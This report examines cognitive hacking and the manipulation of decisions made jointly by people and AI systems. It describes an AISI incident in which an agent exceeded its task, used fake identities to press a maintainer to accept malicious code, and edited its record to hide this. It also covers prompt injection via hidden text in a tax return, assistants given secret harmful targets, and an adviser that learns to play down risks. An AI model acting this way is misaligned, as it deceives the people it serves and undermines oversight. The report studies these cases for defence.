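# Cognitive hacking of human and AI decision-makers: how joint decisions are manipulated and defended

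## What cognitive hacking is and when influence counts as manipulation

Cognitive hacking is an attack through an information system that changes what a decision-maker perceives and therefore does. The computers may work exactly as designed. The term comes from computer security research of the early 2000s, where the decision-maker was a person using a computer. Today, an AI system often gathers the evidence or recommends an answer, and a person approves it. Sometimes an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as buying, messaging or editing files as well as answer questions, then carries it out. A joint decision is one to which at least one person and one AI system contribute information, advice, votes or approval. An attacker can therefore target the AI system and the person's trust in it, as well as the person.

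### The Emulex press release

On the morning of 25 August 2000, Internet Wire, a Los Angeles firm that distributed press releases, put out one that appeared to come from Emulex, a Californian technology company. The release contained false claims that the chief executive had resigned, regulators were investigating the accounts, and a reported profit would become a loss. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had until recently worked at Internet Wire, wrote it. A week earlier he had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The price rose instead, and he faced a loss of over $97,000, so he e-mailed the release to Internet Wire from a computer at a community college, posing as someone who acted for Emulex.

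The US markets regulator, the SEC (2000), set out the timeline when it sued Jakob. Emulex had stood above $113 the day before. Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30, and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell by almost $61 to a low of $43, until Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29. The SEC's figures imply that the shares stood near $104 when the headline appeared; the usual summary, "from $113 to $43", starts from the previous day's price. Once the hoax came out, the price recovered to close at $105.75. Jakob made over $241,000. Investors who had sold in the meantime lost as much as $110 million, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records a prison term of 44 months.

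Jakob did not have to break into anything, because every system involved worked normally. Internet Wire's system distributed his release, the news services repeated it without checking, and the exchange matched buyers with sellers.

In *Semantic Attacks*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) pointed out that the people who lost most in the Emulex case were those with preprogrammed sell orders. Their software reacted to a real price that other people's false beliefs had produced. Even in 2000, then, part of the damage came through software that held no beliefs about the company, which matters more now than it did then.

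### The definition, and the machines it left out

*Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003), which uses Emulex as its leading example, defines cognitive hacking as an attack on a computer or information system that "relies on changing human users' perceptions and corresponding behaviors" to succeed. The chapter also gives a stricter definition, in which the attacker gains access to a system, or breaks into it, to modify a user's behaviour in a way that violates the integrity of the "overall user-information system". That definition would exclude Jakob's Emulex hoax, but the chapter relaxes it by treating the whole web as the computer system, so online fraud and propaganda qualify without a break-in. This report keeps the looser definition. The stricter one is still useful because it treats the user and the machine together as the target, and the integrity of that target includes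 whether the information that reaches the user is correct.

The standard model of computer security at the time, which Carl Landwehr set out in 1981, listed three threats to information: unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding. A false press release sent through the proper channel does not fit easily into any of these categories.

Cybenko and colleagues divide attacks into physical, syntactic and cognitive. Physical attacks hit wires and hardware. Syntactic attacks hit the operating logic of software. Their example is a flaw in an old Microsoft web server that gave intruders administrator privileges, which let them copy credit card numbers without any action by a user. They call both classes "autonomous" because the attacks run entirely inside the computing infrastructure. A cognitive attack works only if someone changes what they do. Attacks often combine these classes. The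 Redesi worm, for example, was a malicious program that recipients installed themselves because it arrived by e-mail disguised as a Microsoft security patch. In *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson also distinguish cognitive hacking from social engineering. In social engineering, a hacker tricks someone into giving up a password in order to mount an autonomous attack, whereas a cognitive hacker's goal is the victim's decision itself.

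Cognitive hacks can be overt or covert. In an overt hack in January 2001, attackers replaced the campaign website of the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon with hostile slogans and did not try to pass their version off as his. A covert hack, like Jakob's, plants misinformation that readers take as genuine. Some cases fall in between. In September 2001 a 20-year-old researcher altered a Reuters story on Yahoo's news site so that a programmer on trial appeared to face the death penalty, which would have made a careful reader suspicious. Cybenko and colleagues regard overt hacks mostly as a nuisance and expect covert ones to have the serious consequences.

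The chapter also describes a still-relevant case in which website owners printed white text on a white background to improve their place in search results. Visitors couldn't see the text, but the search engine's software read it and ranked the page higher. The attack targeted the software in order to change what people would see and choose. Prompt injection works similarly. Text is placed in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats it as an instruction. Whether such text is overt or covert depends on who is reading it.

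So a machine could be a target even within a definition about human users, and the idea of attacking machines this way is older than that definition. In March 1994, the defence analyst Martin Libicki divided attacks on networks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones in *The Mesh and the Net*. He defined a semantic attack as inserting false statements into a network as if they were real, and the victims he had in mind were programs. He expected networks to carry "conversations between intelligent agents". In one of his examples, a customer's software would send loan requests to a thousand banks, and each bank's software would query it and make an offer.

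Libicki then described how to cheat such a system. In his example, a "silicon loan officer" receives requests from many promising clients who want their loans paid into accounts at the People's Bank of the Third World, which is not on the list of registered banks. The program relaxes its rule about registered banks to win the business. The requests turn out to be fake, and the bank, a front for arms dealers, has already received real money. Libicki added that an attacker could prepare by using another program to submit a thousand different applications and work out the lending rules from the replies, unless the bank's program had some randomness in it.

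In a later essay in *What Is Information Warfare?*, Libicki gives the test that best separates semantic attacks from ordinary hacking. A hacked system breaks down, whereas a system under semantic attack keeps running and everyone believes it is working correctly, but its answers no longer match reality. Libicki was not very worried, because few such systems existed and he expected that by the time they were common, digital signatures and human oversight would catch data "that computers accept as real but a human eye would reject as phony". Human oversight can catch such data only if someone is looking at it and that person has not been manipulated too.

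Schneier adopted Libicki's three classes but defined the third, semantic attacks, around people, as attacks on the way "we, as humans, assign meaning to content". He still thought semantic attacks on computers were more serious than those on people, because a program takes in less information than a person making the same decision and cannot demand corroboration. That was a fair description of software in 2000, but an AI agent can look for corroboration, so an attacker can plant some for it to find. Cybenko and colleagues knew that Libicki had written about software agents but specified human users in their own definition. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, likewise adopt a definition of cognitive attacks as operations that "target human minds", with technology as an amplifier. This is too narrow for decisions that people and AI systems make together, so Libicki's original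 scope, which includes software agents, fits them better.

### One loan, five stages

Suppose a baker who trades in her own name asks a bank for a loan to open a second shop. A loan officer handles the request with an AI adviser, a system that makes recommendations but leaves the decisions to people. This invented case is simpler than a real bank's process, but most joint decisions have these stages.

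1. Evidence. The bank collects the application, tax returns, account statements, a credit record and whatever a search turns up. An attacker can forge a document or leave one out. He can also manufacture the surroundings, as Libicki's arms dealers did. In November 1999, in a case that Cybenko and colleagues describe, two students at the University of California, Los Angeles and an associate bought up the shares of a bankrupt company and posted more than 500 messages about an imaginary takeover. The price went from $0.13 to $15 in less than a day.

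2. AI recommendation. The adviser processes the file and produces a rating with reasons. A prompt injection takes effect here, even though the attacker planted it in the evidence: the tax return might carry a line, invisible on paper, that the adviser treats as an order to rate the loan as safe. An attacker with more patience can corrupt the records from which the system learns. Libicki foresaw this too, and warned that computers able to adapt would be open to "false learning based on a flood of false data".

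3. Human reading. The officer reads the recommendation and makes something of it. Reliance is how far she acts on the adviser's output without forming a separate judgement. If her reliance is total, this stage has vanished, and whoever controls the recommendation controls the loan. An attacker can also leave the AI alone and work on the reader. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, sort the openings by perception, attention, memory and judgement. One of their examples is a flood of false alarms that overloads a human operator while the real attack goes by. In the bank this could be forty trivial warnings on the file, with the one that matters somewhere among them.

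4. Discussion. The officer puts questions to the adviser, asks a colleague, or takes the file to a credit committee where other AI agents may have a say. Whoever controls one participant can argue for the loan, and whoever controls several can fake agreement. Jonathan Lebed did the latter at the age of 15, with stock tips posted under a string of invented names. By the account of Cybenko and colleagues, readers believed that 200 different people had written the same message, and he made $800,000 in six months.

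5. Approval. Somebody signs, or a rule releases the money once the rating passes a threshold. Here the attacker can invent a deadline, aim for the threshold, or arrange that the summary on the officer's screen differs from the transaction that her click sets off. The Emulex sell orders belong here. Their owners had given approval in advance, for any fall of a certain size, and had thereby removed the reading and the discussion.

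An attack can enter at one stage and affect later ones. The invisible line is in the evidence, but it influences the recommendation and succeeds only if the human who reads that recommendation lets it through. Someone who audits each stage separately may find nothing wrong, because the bank filed what the applicant sent, the adviser processed what the bank filed, and the officer followed the procedure.

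### Manipulation and its neighbours

Teachers and doctors also change people's perceptions so that they act differently. Cybenko and colleagues count education as a form of "perception management", and they call the line between advertising and posting false stock news difficult to draw. The definition of cognitive hacking describes how a decision is influenced, but explaining what is wrong with influencing it that way requires an account of manipulation.

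An account of cognitive hacking must exclude persuasion, honest error and ordinary hacking. Persuasion offers reasons that the target can inspect and reject. In an honest error, someone passes on a falsehood without trying to manipulate the listener. The news services that repeated Jakob's release were careless, but they were not trying to move the price, even though they published much the same claims he had written. The content of a message therefore isn't enough to determine whether it is cognitive hacking. Ordinary hacking doesn't work by changing beliefs. An intruder who edits the bank's database to show the loan as approved hasn't changed anyone's mind.

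*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking what had moved them. Persuasion and coercion don't count as manipulation because both are open, since even the victim of a threat knows about it. The account suits online systems, which can learn a user's weak points without the user noticing. It has trouble with guilt trips, which can work even when the target recognizes them. For example, a son may give in when his mother sighs that she will manage alone, as always, even though he knows exactly what she is doing.

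*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the main competing accounts of manipulation. On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. This fits subliminal images and hypnosis most clearly, but it fits fraud poorly, because fraud works through the target's reasoning. The investors who sold Emulex reasoned quite well from false reports that the chief executive had left and the accounts were under investigation. If "bypass" is widened to cover every influence that is not itself a reason, wearing a good suit to a loan interview counts as manipulation.

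Another view, which Noggle discusses and defends in one version, is that a manipulator tries to induce a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, attention fixed on the wrong thing, or an emotion that does not fit the situation. This view treats lying as a special case and also covers Jakob. It is hard to settle whose standard decides what counts as faulty, but Noggle uses the influencer's. A person therefore manipulates when he pushes someone towards a belief or feeling that he himself considers wrong, but not when he spreads a false rumour he sincerely believes. The view explains pressure less well, because nagging, for example, may wear a person down without giving them any mistaken belief. Noggle's survey treats pressure as a separate category.

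All of these were written with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and colleagues, 2023) focuses on AI systems and considers four factors: whether the system has an incentive to change someone, whether it does so with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. An incentive exists when changing the person would raise the system's score in training. The paper's own definition leaves out harm. It counts a system as manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human, or another agent, intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" make this a claim about the system's behaviour rather than its inner life.

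### Three cases at the bank

The accounts differ on particular cases. In one, the baker's accountant sends a report that gets every figure right but omits that her biggest customer has given notice. In another, the baker writes to the credit committee that she is going to appeal to its sympathy, then describes the four employees who will lose their jobs if she cannot expand. In the third, the bank trained its adviser partly on whether officers accepted its recommendations. During training, the adviser came to state the risks late and in soft words, because officers then accepted more often. Nobody asked for this or knows about it.

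| Account | True but selective report | Announced emotional appeal | Adviser that steers without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the officer could not easily spot the gap | No | Hidden, but nobody intends it |
| Bypassed reason | No | Only if feeling crowds out thought | Depends on the technique it learned |
| Faulty mental state | Yes | Only if the feeling does not fit the facts | The fault is there, but nobody is trying to cause it |
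| Carroll and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, if it acts as if it were after acceptance |

The selective report is a serious problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The officer reasoned correctly from the information she had. The accountant exploited that reasoning, along with her fair assumption that a report on a business would mention the loss of its main customer. Any account that doesn't count this as manipulation is incomplete, and the gap would be large for decisions made with AI advisers, since most of what an adviser does is choose which true things to mention.

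On the hidden-influence view, the emotional appeal is not manipulation, because the baker announces it. This is the clearest answer any of the views gives, but it may be too simple. The announcement does help, since the committee can prepare to resist the appeal or decide that jobs are not its concern. But an announced appeal can still influence the committee. If the baker had invented the employees' hardship, or if the committee were unable to resist, the announcement would excuse very little. It also seems right to consider whether the sympathy fits the facts, as the view based on faulty mental states does. Four people losing their jobs is a reason to feel sympathy, and a lender may properly give it some weight.

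People disagree most about the adviser, because they disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Those who think it does can argue that the word would otherwise cover everything that misleads people, including badly designed forms and broken thermometers, which don't manipulate anybody. But an officer who approves a bad loan is in the same position whether or not someone meant her to, and she can't inspect the adviser for intentions. The "as if" in Carroll and colleagues' definition is a reasonable compromise because it can be tested by retraining the adviser with a reward that no longer depends on what officers accept. If the soft wording about risk disappears, it was there to gain acceptance. Otherwise, the adviser just writes poorly and is more like the broken thermometer.

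For defending decisions, a sensible working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits the target's reasoning, whether or not anyone planned it. Blame, however, requires a person with a purpose, whether at the trainer, the vendor or the bank. It also seems right to leave harm out of the definition. If a loan officer approves a loan because of an adviser's slanted wording, the adviser has taken the decision away from her even if the loan turns out well.

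Cognitive hacking and manipulation therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other. The adviser that picked up its slant in training manipulates, but because hacking requires an attacker, this becomes hacking only if a person arranges the reward to produce the slant or finds the slant and uses it. The people who defaced Sharon's website carried out a cognitive hack in Cybenko and colleagues' sense, but on the hidden-influence view they manipulated no one.

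### Can an AI agent be manipulated?

The invisible line in the tax return changes the adviser's rating. We could say that the applicant manipulated the adviser or that she made it malfunction.

The case for malfunction is that the philosophical accounts of manipulation concern people, who have their own reasons and a claim to act on them. Manipulation is objectionable because it takes that away. An AI system that obeys a stray line of text has failed to separate the material it should assess from the instructions it should follow. Programmers have long known similar faults in databases, where text entered into a form can run as a command, and nobody thinks the database has been wronged. Libicki's example of a nuclear reactor supports the same view. The reactor shuts itself down when its sensors detect signs of an earthquake, and an attacker feeds them false signs. The attacker has fooled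 the reactor only figuratively, and the remedy is more and better sensors of different types.

The case for calling the attack on Libicki's silicon loan officer manipulation rests on how it works. The program has a rule about unregistered banks and revises it after seeing false evidence that the rule is losing it business. The attack needs no hidden instruction. Libicki remarks that a rush of customers could make a bank seem legitimate to such software if it worked "the way bankers do", and that real bankers had fallen for much the same thing with Penn Square, a bank in Oklahoma. If the same false evidence misleads a banker and a program through the same inference, it is odd to call the banker manipulated and the program broken. A program can be manipulated without being conscious, as long as there is a standard for what it ought to conclude from its evidence and someone exploits the way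 it draws conclusions so that it falls short of that standard. Carroll and colleagues leave room for this reading when they write "or another agent".

Each answer seems right about a different kind of attack. When an AI system simply obeys a piece of text, the failure is closer to malfunction, because the text gives no reason for the rating and an engineer could in principle fix the problem without making the system any better at judging loans. When the system weighs false or slanted evidence and finds it convincing, the attack is closer to manipulation, and the remedies resemble those for a person, such as checking the source or asking what is missing. A single document can contain both kinds of attack, and many cases will fall between them. For instance, a forged note from the bank's head of credit works partly as an order and partly as evidence of what the bank wants.

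Whether the AI system is itself wronged is a separate question, and the loan example counts as manipulation either way. The officer and the bank bear the loss. As in the white text and search engine examples, the attack reaches a person through the machine, and that person has been manipulated even if the machine has only malfunctioned.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, contains a legal test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets four conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their objective or effect must be to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.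 This must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

This is a hybrid of the philosophers' accounts. "Objective or effect" means that nobody need have intended the distortion, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, of February 2025, the ban covers systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which eases the tension. The bank's adviser could therefore fall under the ban. Covertness is not always necessary either, since recital 29 of the Act includes techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion,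 which the guidelines distinguish largely by its openness and its respect for the person's own choice. It does require harm, which Carroll and colleagues dropped. The Article may apply if the adviser's soft wording leads to a loan that the baker cannot repay and she loses her home, but not if the second shop does well, regardless of how the officer came to sign.

The test barely applies when the target is an AI system. It requires that a person's behaviour be distorted and a person's ability to decide be impaired, and the Article covers AI systems only as the means of manipulation. An applicant who hides a line of text in a tax return has used a document, not an AI system. If the bank pays out automatically above a certain rating, no person has made a decision that could be distorted. If an officer signs, one can argue that the adviser passed the deception on to her, so the system under attack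 is also the one deploying the technique. That would put the bank or its supplier in breach, although they are victims too. Recital 29 gives them some protection, since it does not presume an intention to distort where the distortion comes from outside factors that they could not control or reasonably foresee. It is doubtful whether prompt injection still counts as unforeseeable.

The Act deals with attacks on AI systems separately, in Article 15. This article will impose a cybersecurity duty on providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Providers will have to make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs, for example with poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. European law in effect treats a successful attack on an AI system as a malfunction and applies the concept of manipulation only to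 people. The applicant who wrote the hidden line would be liable, if at all, under the ordinary law of fraud and computer misuse.

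## How human decision-makers are steered

In most joint decisions, a person still reads the AI system's recommendation and acts on it. An attacker can steer that person by supplying false or selective evidence, or by exploiting habits of judgement that usually work well. A newer method is to use a system that learns from the person's responses and adapts its persuasion to them. Real attacks mix these methods freely, but there is less evidence on adaptive persuasion than on the other two.

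### What a false belief costs

Cybenko and colleagues model a misinformed decision as a bet on a horse race. A bettor divides all her money among the horses, putting a share $b_i$ on horse $i$. That horse wins with probability $p_i$ and pays $o_i$ for every unit bet on it. If it wins, she ends the race with $b_i o_i$ times the money she started with. Over a long run of independent races, horse $i$ wins about a share $p_i$ of them, so her average growth per race is

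$$W(b) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (b_i o_i).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and growth of one bit per race means that her money doubles each time.

The best she can do is bet in proportion to the true chances, $b = p$, whatever the odds. To see why, compare that bet with any other:

$$W(p) - W(b) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{b_i} = D(p\,\|\,b).$$

The odds cancel, leaving the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $b$ from $p$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The divergence is never negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, its negative, $\sum_i p_i \ln (b_i/p_i)$, is at most $\sum_i (b_i - p_i)$, which is zero because $b$ and $p$ each add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when $b = p$, so every other bet grows more slowly.

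If an attacker convinces her that the chances are $q$, she applies the same rule and bets $b = q$. By the equation above, she loses exactly $D(p\,\|\,q)$ bits per race compared with what she would have made knowing the truth. The loss comes entirely from the false belief, since her reasoning is correct.

Suppose two horses race, each with a true chance of 0.5, and a winning bet on either returns twice the stake. An informed bettor puts half her money on each horse and gets it all back every time, so her growth is zero. An attacker persuades his victim that the first horse has a chance of 0.8, so she puts 80% of her money on it and 20% on the other. She ends up with 1.6 times her money if the first horse wins and 0.4 times if it loses.

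- She expects $0.8 \log_2 1.6 + 0.2 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$ bits per race, or growth of about 21%.
- She gets $0.5 \log_2 1.6 + 0.5 \log_2 0.4 \approx -0.32$ bits per race, which multiplies her money by 0.8.

One win and one loss leave her with 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 of her money, the same as losing a fifth twice. After ten races, her expected wealth is nearly seven times her original stake, but she typically has about a tenth of that stake.

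Although the typical victim is ruined, at these odds the average wealth of many victims stays where it started, because a few of them have long winning streaks. A bookmaker would therefore make nothing from the deception on average. An attacker who wants the victim's money, and not just her ruin, has to offer worse odds or trade against a market price, as Jakob did with Emulex.

The loss also rises steeply with the size of the error. A victim who believes 0.55 instead of 0.5 loses about half a per cent of her money per race, which she would hardly notice. If she believes 0.99, she loses four-fifths per race, and if she is certain, she bets everything on the first horse and is ruined the first time it loses. In this model, an attacker does most damage by making people overconfident, and a small bias in an adviser may do very little harm.

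None of this requires a lie. Suppose a tipster knows four independent facts about the race. Two are each twice as likely to be true if the first horse will win as if it will lose, and the other two are each half as likely. Together the four facts cancel out, so the horse's chance of winning stays at 0.5. If the tipster passes on only the first two, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the victim puts the chance at 0.8. He has told her only true things, like the accountant who left out the departing customer. She could have protected herself only by asking how he chose which facts to share.

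Cybenko and colleagues were mainly interested in an earlier step, getting the victim to play at all. An attacker can do this by making her expected growth look larger than it is, and can work out in advance which number to change. With the first horse's odds fixed at 3, they found that apparent growth responded most to the odds on the second horse, especially when the first was unlikely to win. Exaggerating the prize for an outcome the victim already expects can therefore be effective.

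The model leaves out learning. A bettor who watches the first horse lose half its races will soon stop believing that its chance of winning is 0.8. She cannot correct her belief this way if she makes only a single large decision, or if the attacker controls the results she sees.

### Steering through habits of judgement

Unlike the bettor, people don't update perfectly on their evidence. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of experiments on how people handle false information. People tend to believe what they hear, whether or not they are under mental strain. A statement seems truer when they have come across it before, and each further repetition adds a little less to this effect. They give more weight to sources that seem credible or seem to share their outlook, and strong emotion makes them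 worse at telling true from false. A false claim can keep influencing their judgement after someone has corrected it.

These habits make sense when most people are honest, but they become a weakness when someone can artificially repeat a claim or fake a credible source. Warnings and time to think reduce some of the errors. But in most of this research, people judge whether statements are true, and their answers are a poor guide to what they do. In one experiment in the review, people chose to share 16% of the headlines they had identified as false.

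Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, measured whether a program could steer people's choices. They first trained a small neural network to predict what people do in a simple task, using data from people who had played it normally. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the first network towards a target. Training the adversary on a model of people avoided the enormous number of human trials it would otherwise have needed. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online.

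In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task. The researchers trained the network on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people saw. It rewarded the target square until they had settled on it, then assigned rewards to the other square in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it, so they never saw those rewards. If someone strayed, it briefly increased the rewards on the target to bring them back. This is close to the tipster's trick, since every reward was real and people were misled by which ones they saw. But the bettor can learn from the races, whereas here the adversary controlled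 the evidence people could learn from.

The tactics depended on the kind of learner. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached 73% against that algorithm, but only 58% against the network that imitated people. The adversary trained on human data reached 76% against that network, so the weakness it exploited was fairly specific to how people choose.

The second task was a test of attention with 350 rounds. People pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the rounds. The adversary set the order of the shapes and placed more of the rare ones towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order. The effect was small, but the adversary could change only the order and had no information about how each person was doing.

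A ten-round investment game gave the adversary more scope to steer people. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give any part of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled that part, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner, built to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, built to equalise earnings, played against 155 people and narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fairer result, though they are no more aware of being steered.

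### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the choice and investment tasks, the adversary adjusted to each person's past choices. In a conversation, people reveal much more about what they want and what worries them, and a system can use all of it.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Each person considered three invented situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist, or one with a low price and a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant for at least ten turns.

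All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative one had a secret target among the harmful options. It earned 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same target and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

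| Share of cases | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal troubles: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal troubles: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues give slightly different figures for harmful purchases in their abstract, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden target. The gap is large either way, and it is more informative than the hidden-target assistant's rate alone, because a fair number of people moved to a harmful option even after talking to the neutral assistant.

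The list of techniques added almost nothing to the rate of harmful choices, so anyone who can write a goal into an assistant's instructions could apparently get most of the effect without knowing any psychology. The assistant with the list mostly tried to make people feel good. Fabricated information made up only 3.9% of its replies about purchases, so a check for false statements would have passed most of what it wrote. About 87% of those who discussed purchases with the second assistant, which had no list, found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. That figure rose to 29% for the assistant with the list, which suggests that the techniques made the motive a little easier to notice.

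Every assistant, including the neutral one, also received the user's scores on a short personality questionnaire. Because every assistant had the scores, the trial can't show whether tailoring the conversation to the user made any difference.

### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Its members came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The conversation usually lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether the persuader was a person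 or an AI system. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

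The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI system by 4.1 points.

Holding the AI system to roughly the debaters' message length and speed did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. On this evidence, the advantage comes mainly from volume, and a system may not need to know much about a person to persuade them.

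### Persuasion or manipulation?

Accurate arguments can also change people's opinions a great deal, and sometimes they should. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing many true and relevant facts hasn't been manipulated. Researchers therefore can't identify manipulation from the size of the change alone. They also have to record something like the persuader's aim or whether the claims were true.

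The trial by Sabour and colleagues does this best. They fixed the assistants' aims and the quality of the options in advance, so they can attribute the extra harmful choices to the hidden target. Their main results don't separate the possible effects of falsehoods, convenient omissions and flattery, which call for different defences.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary offered no arguments, so it did not persuade people in the ordinary sense. It fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence well, because its design was deliberate and hard for people to discover. It fits the account based on bypassed reason less well, because people drew a sensible conclusion from the rewards they saw.

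Hackenburg and colleagues checked the facts their AI persuaders supplied, but they can't divide their result into persuasion and manipulation. The persuaders had instructions to supply information, not to deceive, but their accuracy varied widely between models. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. Whether people felt their partner had made things up also had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). These are associations, and contested policies have no agreed right answer against which to judge people's final views. A cleaner test would randomly assign some AI persuaders to make only accurate and balanced claims while keeping the number of claims the same. If the effect persisted, most of it would be honest persuasion.

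The targets were poor at detecting manipulation, which is the more troubling result for someone defending a decision. Feeling that one has learned a lot and having no suspicions are both weak evidence that the information was sound.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person's decision without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's test of whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious attempt, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, where a volunteer maintainer decides which contributions to accept.

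The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to SC Media (2026), the challenger was a 24-year-old outside the project who warned that the code would install malware, and the agent used a second account to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code.

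All three routes are recognisable here. The identities were false evidence that other people supported the change, they exploited the weight people give to apparent agreement, and the agent changed its approach when it met resistance. The maintainer could inspect the code itself and heard from someone the agent didn't control, advantages that the participants in the experiments mostly lacked.

AISI is cautious in its conclusions because it had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also could not be certain when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a faulty task description made the challenge look impossible to complete legitimately. The case shows that such an attempt can arise without a human manipulator, but one refusal is little evidence of how often others would refuse. AISI thought the margin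 was narrow in several of the incidents because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Do short experiments overstate the danger?

A fair criticism of these experiments is that they show what happens when people with little to lose listen closely to a stranger for a few minutes. Sabour and colleagues' participants were choosing imaginary products for an imaginary user. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus a cent per reward in the choice task. Outside a paid study, few people would discuss a policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, and those who did would also hear from friends, rivals and the news. Allred and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether false information has much effect at scale, partly because it may be a small fraction of what people consume.

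The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Multiplying the immediate effect by the number of voters therefore gives a badly inflated figure.

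But the remaining 1.9 points also suggest that people weren't merely clicking through or pleasing the researchers, since the effect of such answers shouldn't last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment also used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7. A pound is still a small stake, and when the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

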